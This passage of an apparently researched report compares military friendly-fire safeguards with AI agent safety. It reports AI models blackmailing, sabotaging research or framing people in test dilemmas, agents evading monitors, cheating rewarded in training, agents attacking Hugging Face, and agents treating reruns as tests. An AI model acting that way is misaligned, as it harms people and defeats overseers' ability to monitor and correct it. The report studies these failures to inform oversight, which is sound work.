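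None of this stops an agent from misleading the person who renews its permission, so developers also use monitors. Many monitors read the agent's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Monitors also have other blind spots, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of records of evasive agent behavior built to exploit the weaknesses of leading monitoring systems. Monitors can catch misconduct that the permissions allow, but because of these gaps, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

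### Training models to behave well

Training is the only one of these safeguards meant to remove an agent's willingness to harm its overseers. Kutasov and colleagues tested several training methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Without extra training, the model misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials.

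Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 per cent.

A very different set of examples achieved as much with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these, the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the assistant itself was never tempted to misbehave. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act).

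Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit to see whether the improvement carried over. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct in the audit, so developers lose a warning sign while much of the underlying problem remains. A military force that trained a targeting agent on the agent's own acceptance trials would have the same problem.

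Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness. But Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which matters if a contractor gives a model a new name and role inside a weapon.

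Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some training carries over from advice to action, but only on a limited set of tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training fixes for ten kinds of failure. Those fixes improved scores on the benchmarks they targeted, so they need the same kind of separate audit before anyone relies on them elsewhere.

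Alignment training addresses obstacle removal far more than misidentification, because a loyal system that mistakes a friend for an enemy will still attack it. Even for obstacle removal, Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. OpenAI found that a training run behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face had rewarded cheating.

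Low rates also add up across many agents. If each of 300 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of turning on its overseers, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Agents that share a model and exchange messages are not independent, so they might all behave well or nearly all misbehave together. Whether one agent misbehaved or many did, the damage would depend on what their permissions let them reach.

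## Procedures, training and the conduct of investigations

Commanders can also reduce friendly fire without new equipment by changing who may order a shot, which routes aircraft fly and what crews practise. Most of these measures take time or weaken a defence.

### Four procedures and their costs

The strictest procedure removes the crew's authority to fire without permission, as the Air Force did after Patriot destroyed its second friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Crews in that war had 30 to 90 seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. If every time in that range were equally likely, the crew's own work took 15 seconds and a call for permission took another 45, half the missiles would arrive before the crew could fire. Commanders could require permission only for shots at aircraft, because aircraft often leave crews more time. But crews could still fire at a friendly jet without permission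 if the computer labeled it as a missile, as it did in both Patriot shootdowns.

A fixed route home gives a battery's crew reason to think that anything flying along it is friendly. Larry Lewis, writing for the American research organisation CNA (2018), lists the decision not to set up such routes among the missed chances to save the F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down. That jet and its partner were steering around Iraqi missile sites, so a fixed route might have exposed them to those missiles. A damaged jet may be unable to follow the route, and an enemy who discovers it can wait beside it or fly along it. Planners must also consider where the batteries are, which those who set the Tornado's return procedure did not do.

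Joint planning lets each unit know where the others will be. At Nasiriyah in Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a company of US Marines that was stuck in mud and under fire called for air support without knowing that another company had crossed a bridge. The pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. They attacked at least eight times and killed at least 10 Marines, by CNA's count. When the Marines north of the bridge tried to retreat across it, the company that had called for air support told the pilots to stop them.

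Five days later, near Basra, two A-10 pilots saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the panels that mark friendly vehicles. They were right to ask their controller, but the controller was misinformed and said there were no friendly forces nearby. The pilots decided that the objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. Better planning takes staff time and can delay an operation, and the plan goes out of date when the enemy acts unexpectedly.

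A cease-fire call usually comes too late to stop the first shot, but it can limit the harm. The British unit near Basra used red smoke and a radio message. At Nasiriyah the attacks went on for about 20 minutes before anyone recognised the possibility of friendly fire. If the eight attacks came at equal intervals, a call that took effect after five minutes would have prevented six of them. Letting anyone halt the firing adds little risk when the target is a convoy that poses no immediate threat, but far more on a ship under missile attack. An enemy can also imitate the call unless it carries proof of who sent it.

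### Control before the final decision

By 2018 governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for four years, and many participants wanted a person to approve every shot. Lewis argued that human control should cover the whole process of using force, including planning, because people often get the final decision wrong. Misidentification by people accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan.

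The main evidence for this view is a change of practice in Afghanistan from 2009. Planners began placing snipers in advance so troops would need fewer bombs, and they used surveillance to learn what normal activity looked like in an area. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under fire. According to CNA, civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in friendly casualties. This before-and-after comparison had no control group and measured harm to civilians, so it is better evidence for the method than for an expected fall in friendly fire.

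Lewis also reports that drones in Afghanistan, despite their high-resolution cameras, caused incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. He blames a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. The F/A-18 shootdown had similar causes. An AWACS was tracking the jets as friendly, but the Patriot operators did not match its tracks with their own.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that a human should make the final decision in ground combat. Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that software that flags contradictions might have helped, but that only a person can judge intent in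 such chaos.

The example fits Lewis's argument better than Ramos's own conclusion, because an experienced leader used judgement but the information was wrong. Ramos also considers the open ocean and structured airspace more suitable for autonomous weapons, yet Patriot and the Gettysburg both shot down friendly jets.

However, Lewis was concerned with mistakes. A system that treated its operators as obstacles could also mislead the planners, so a weapon lock that only a person can release has value that this evidence does not cover.

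### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats called it deliberately vague in 2016, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop"; CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points about the 2012 version.

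The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes friendly fire and would include a drone that deliberately attacked its own operator. Developers must reduce the risk of such engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify, while still meeting the weapon's objectives.

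Testing must be realistic, allow for an enemy who adapts and check for unexpected behaviour. Developers must test again after software changes and watch for changes in the surroundings that require more tests. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its display must clearly show the weapon's status, and the services must certify that operators have had suitable training.

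Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive's wording does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them individually. In those 20 minutes, a friendly column moving at 40 km/h could have travelled 13 km, possibly into the search area.

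Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks are among the exemptions. Patriot and Aegis, the weapons with the best-documented friendly-fire record, fall into this category, so they still need testing but can skip the senior review.

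The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of such waivers. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also does not bind the CIA.

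Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 version of the directive made the review easier to carry out by adding a flowchart and a working group, but it added no major new limits. The clearer rules did not prevent the Gettysburg shootdown almost two years later. The directive covers weapons that people fire as well as autonomous ones, and its requirements to retest software and show operators the system's status were already in force at the time.

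On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty revision risked friendly fire. He asked how the new text would prevent it, including when software only recommends a target. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident to get the host country to restrict American bases.

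It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so this report describes the requirements in the 2023 text. A Senate committee has approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

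*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Those weapons will have to tell enemy drones from friendly ones, many of which carry no IFF.

### Army and Navy crews

Training affects how crews use the systems the Pentagon approves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks automatically and have semi-automatic and automatic modes.

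The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone, and taught them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human ones.

The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a battle with Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Training the crew to distrust Aegis would have made that error more likely.

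The Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet a month after the Georgetown study appeared. The Navy had supposedly taught its crews to be sceptical of their identification equipment, yet this crew relied on it too much. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, helps to explain how both could be true. It warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, though, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew could therefore know that the equipment was unreliable and still treat silence as hostile whenever it felt rushed. It is not known whether the Gettysburg's crew had learned this rule, but their decision was consistent with it.

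The comparison is still useful evidence that a service can make its crews rely more or less on the same kind of machine. It is weak evidence that the Navy's way is safer, because Patriot crews in 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles with many friendly aircraft overhead, Navy ships faced different threats, and nobody has compared errors per friendly flight in the two services. The Gettysburg incident also weakens the case for simply adding people, which the Army tried when it tested a larger command post modelled on the Navy's.

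### Practising restraint and rare failures

Laboratory studies suggest that people can learn to withhold fire. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) found that people who shot more simulated civilians were worse at stopping an action they had already begun, though their movements were not more impulsive in general. Practice at stopping reduced the number of civilians they shot.

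This kind of training would help a soldier who recognises a friend while squeezing the trigger. It would have done little for the F-15 pilots of 1994 or the Gettysburg's crew, who acted on a false belief. The experiment also used a simulated gun, and its targets were civilians instead of fellow soldiers, so the size of the training's effect may not carry over to combat.

People who supervise machines can practise with a machine that makes mistakes, because real errors are too rare to learn from. About 60 Patriot units served in the 2003 campaign and shot down only two friendly aircraft, so most crews never saw such an error. If a crew practises 100 engagements a year and instructors make a friendly jet appear as a missile in one of every 20, the crew will face five such errors a year.

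The evidence that this works is promising but thin. Hawley's coaching trial with Patriot crews went well, and the battery that had shot down the F/A-18 held its fire when more false missiles appeared the next day. But both results came soon after the coaching or the shootdown, so they do not show whether practice keeps a supervisor alert through months of uneventful watches.

Too much practice with the machine's errors could also make crews hesitate when a real missile arrives, much as the Oklahoma students came to distrust a reliable aid. Instructors therefore need to show crews the errors and tell them how often they occur in service. They should also vary the faults, since a crew that always sees the same false track will learn to recognise the exercise.

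### How long inquiries take and what they publish

Instructors can rehearse only the failures they have heard about, which makes the speed and openness of investigations important. Britain's defence ministry aimed to finish its boards of inquiry within 14 weeks, unless outside matters such as a police investigation held them up. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists how long the four fatal friendly-fire cases of the 2003 invasion actually took:

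| Case, March 2003 | Months to finish | Further months to publish | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot shoots down a Tornado | 12 | 2 | Study of the jet's IFF; American data in an incompatible format |
| British tank fires on another | 28 | 4 | Police inquiry first; new evidence; tests involving depleted uranium dust |
| American A-10s attack British vehicles | 14 | 20 | Waiting for the American report, then for its declassification |
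| Royal Marine landing craft comes under fire | 8 | 26 | Police inquiries first; Navy unaware that it had to publish |

Even the quickest board took more than twice the target time, and three of the four reports appeared more than two and a half years after the deaths. Some of the delay improved the result, because the tank inquiry reopened when new evidence emerged, but the landing-craft report went unpublished for 26 months with no benefit.

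Investigators can warn people before they finish their investigation. Within 12 days of the 2014 air strike in Afghanistan, the Air Force told aircrew about identifying friendly forces. An early warning like this gives investigators time to complete a full report without leaving other crews exposed to a known fault.

An outside review is slower still but can correct the first inquiry. The Government Accountability Office published its review of the Black Hawk investigation in 1997, three years after the shootdown. The review corrected the Air Force board on the failed IFF check and on the authority of the officer aboard the AWACS, although the Pentagon refused some of the interviews the auditors wanted.

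Secrecy also limits what others can learn. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone followed the recommendations on the 2014 strike, because they were withheld from the published report. The Navy's 2025 summary on the Gettysburg omits the equipment faults. The Navy has a good reason to hide weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, but it could still publish whether it has completed each repair.

Blaming an individual can be fair and still do little to prevent the next incident. Ramos took responsibility for the order to fire immediately, but that did not explain why every source of information had pointed to the wrong place. After the Gettysburg's captain left, other ships continued to use the same faulty software. Fear of punishment may also make witnesses less frank. But an inquiry that ignored conduct would miss cases like that of the F-15 pilots, who broke a rule their commanders had recently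 restated.

### Investigating an AI agent

METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents came out within weeks of the attack, far sooner than any of the British reports, partly because investigators had the agents' written reasoning and messages. This shows that an inquiry into an AI incident needs such records.

A company must preserve its logs while it responds to an incident. OpenAI's staff wiped the agents' first message board during repairs, and the Patriot investigators of 2003 had no data from the battalion's recorders. A company should copy the logs before it repairs anything and store them where its agents cannot alter them.

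Investigators also need the model itself, which METR could not run because OpenAI had withdrawn it. With the model, they can give an agent the same task many times and change one detail, which they cannot do with a Patriot crew. Suppose an agent deletes a live database in 40 of 100 reruns. If a clear label reduces that to 2, the deletions were mostly due to misidentification. If the agent still deletes it in 38, it had probably identified the database correctly and deleted it anyway. Reruns are imperfect, since an agent may treat a rerun as a test, and it would be hard to recreate the exchanges among 1,200 agents.

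METR was only partly independent, because OpenAI chose the period covered and had developed the model used to read the transcripts. Investigators would be more independent if they could examine earlier dates when the evidence pointed to them, and use another developer's model as a check.

Publication helped in this case because OpenAI released its own account, so readers could compare the two. Military incidents may get less scrutiny. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. An independent inquiry would still be possible, but the services would have to arrange it. Their contracts with developers would need to guarantee access to logs and to the exact version of the model, since the developer may hold both.

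### Lessons that lasted and lessons that faded

Military forces have repeatedly identified a danger and then encountered it again. Hawley's 1992 warning did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns, and testers were still finding similar errors long afterwards. In 2007, Parliament's spending watchdog repeated its 2002 complaint about slow progress. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had seen an agent using a message board weeks before the attack.

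Forces can also fail to apply lessons from one war in another. American forces in Iraq changed their tactics in 2005 to avoid shooting civilians at checkpoints and near convoys. According to CNA, they did not carry those changes over to Afghanistan, where troops were facing the same problem.

Later lessons from Afghanistan lasted longer. The military included them in pre-deployment training and in a handbook for every soldier sent there, and it used the improved methods from the first day of the campaign against Islamic State. A national policy followed in 2016. This suggests a lesson is more likely to survive when each new unit has to learn it before going to war than when it depends on the people who were there.

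Investigation records probably understate how much organisations learn, because they include repeated failures but not the accidents that lessons prevented. An organisation can look for this missing evidence by recreating the conditions of the original failure, without warning, after most of the people involved have moved on. On a ship like the Gettysburg, instructors could hide a returning jet's IFF replies during an exercise and record whether the crew fires.
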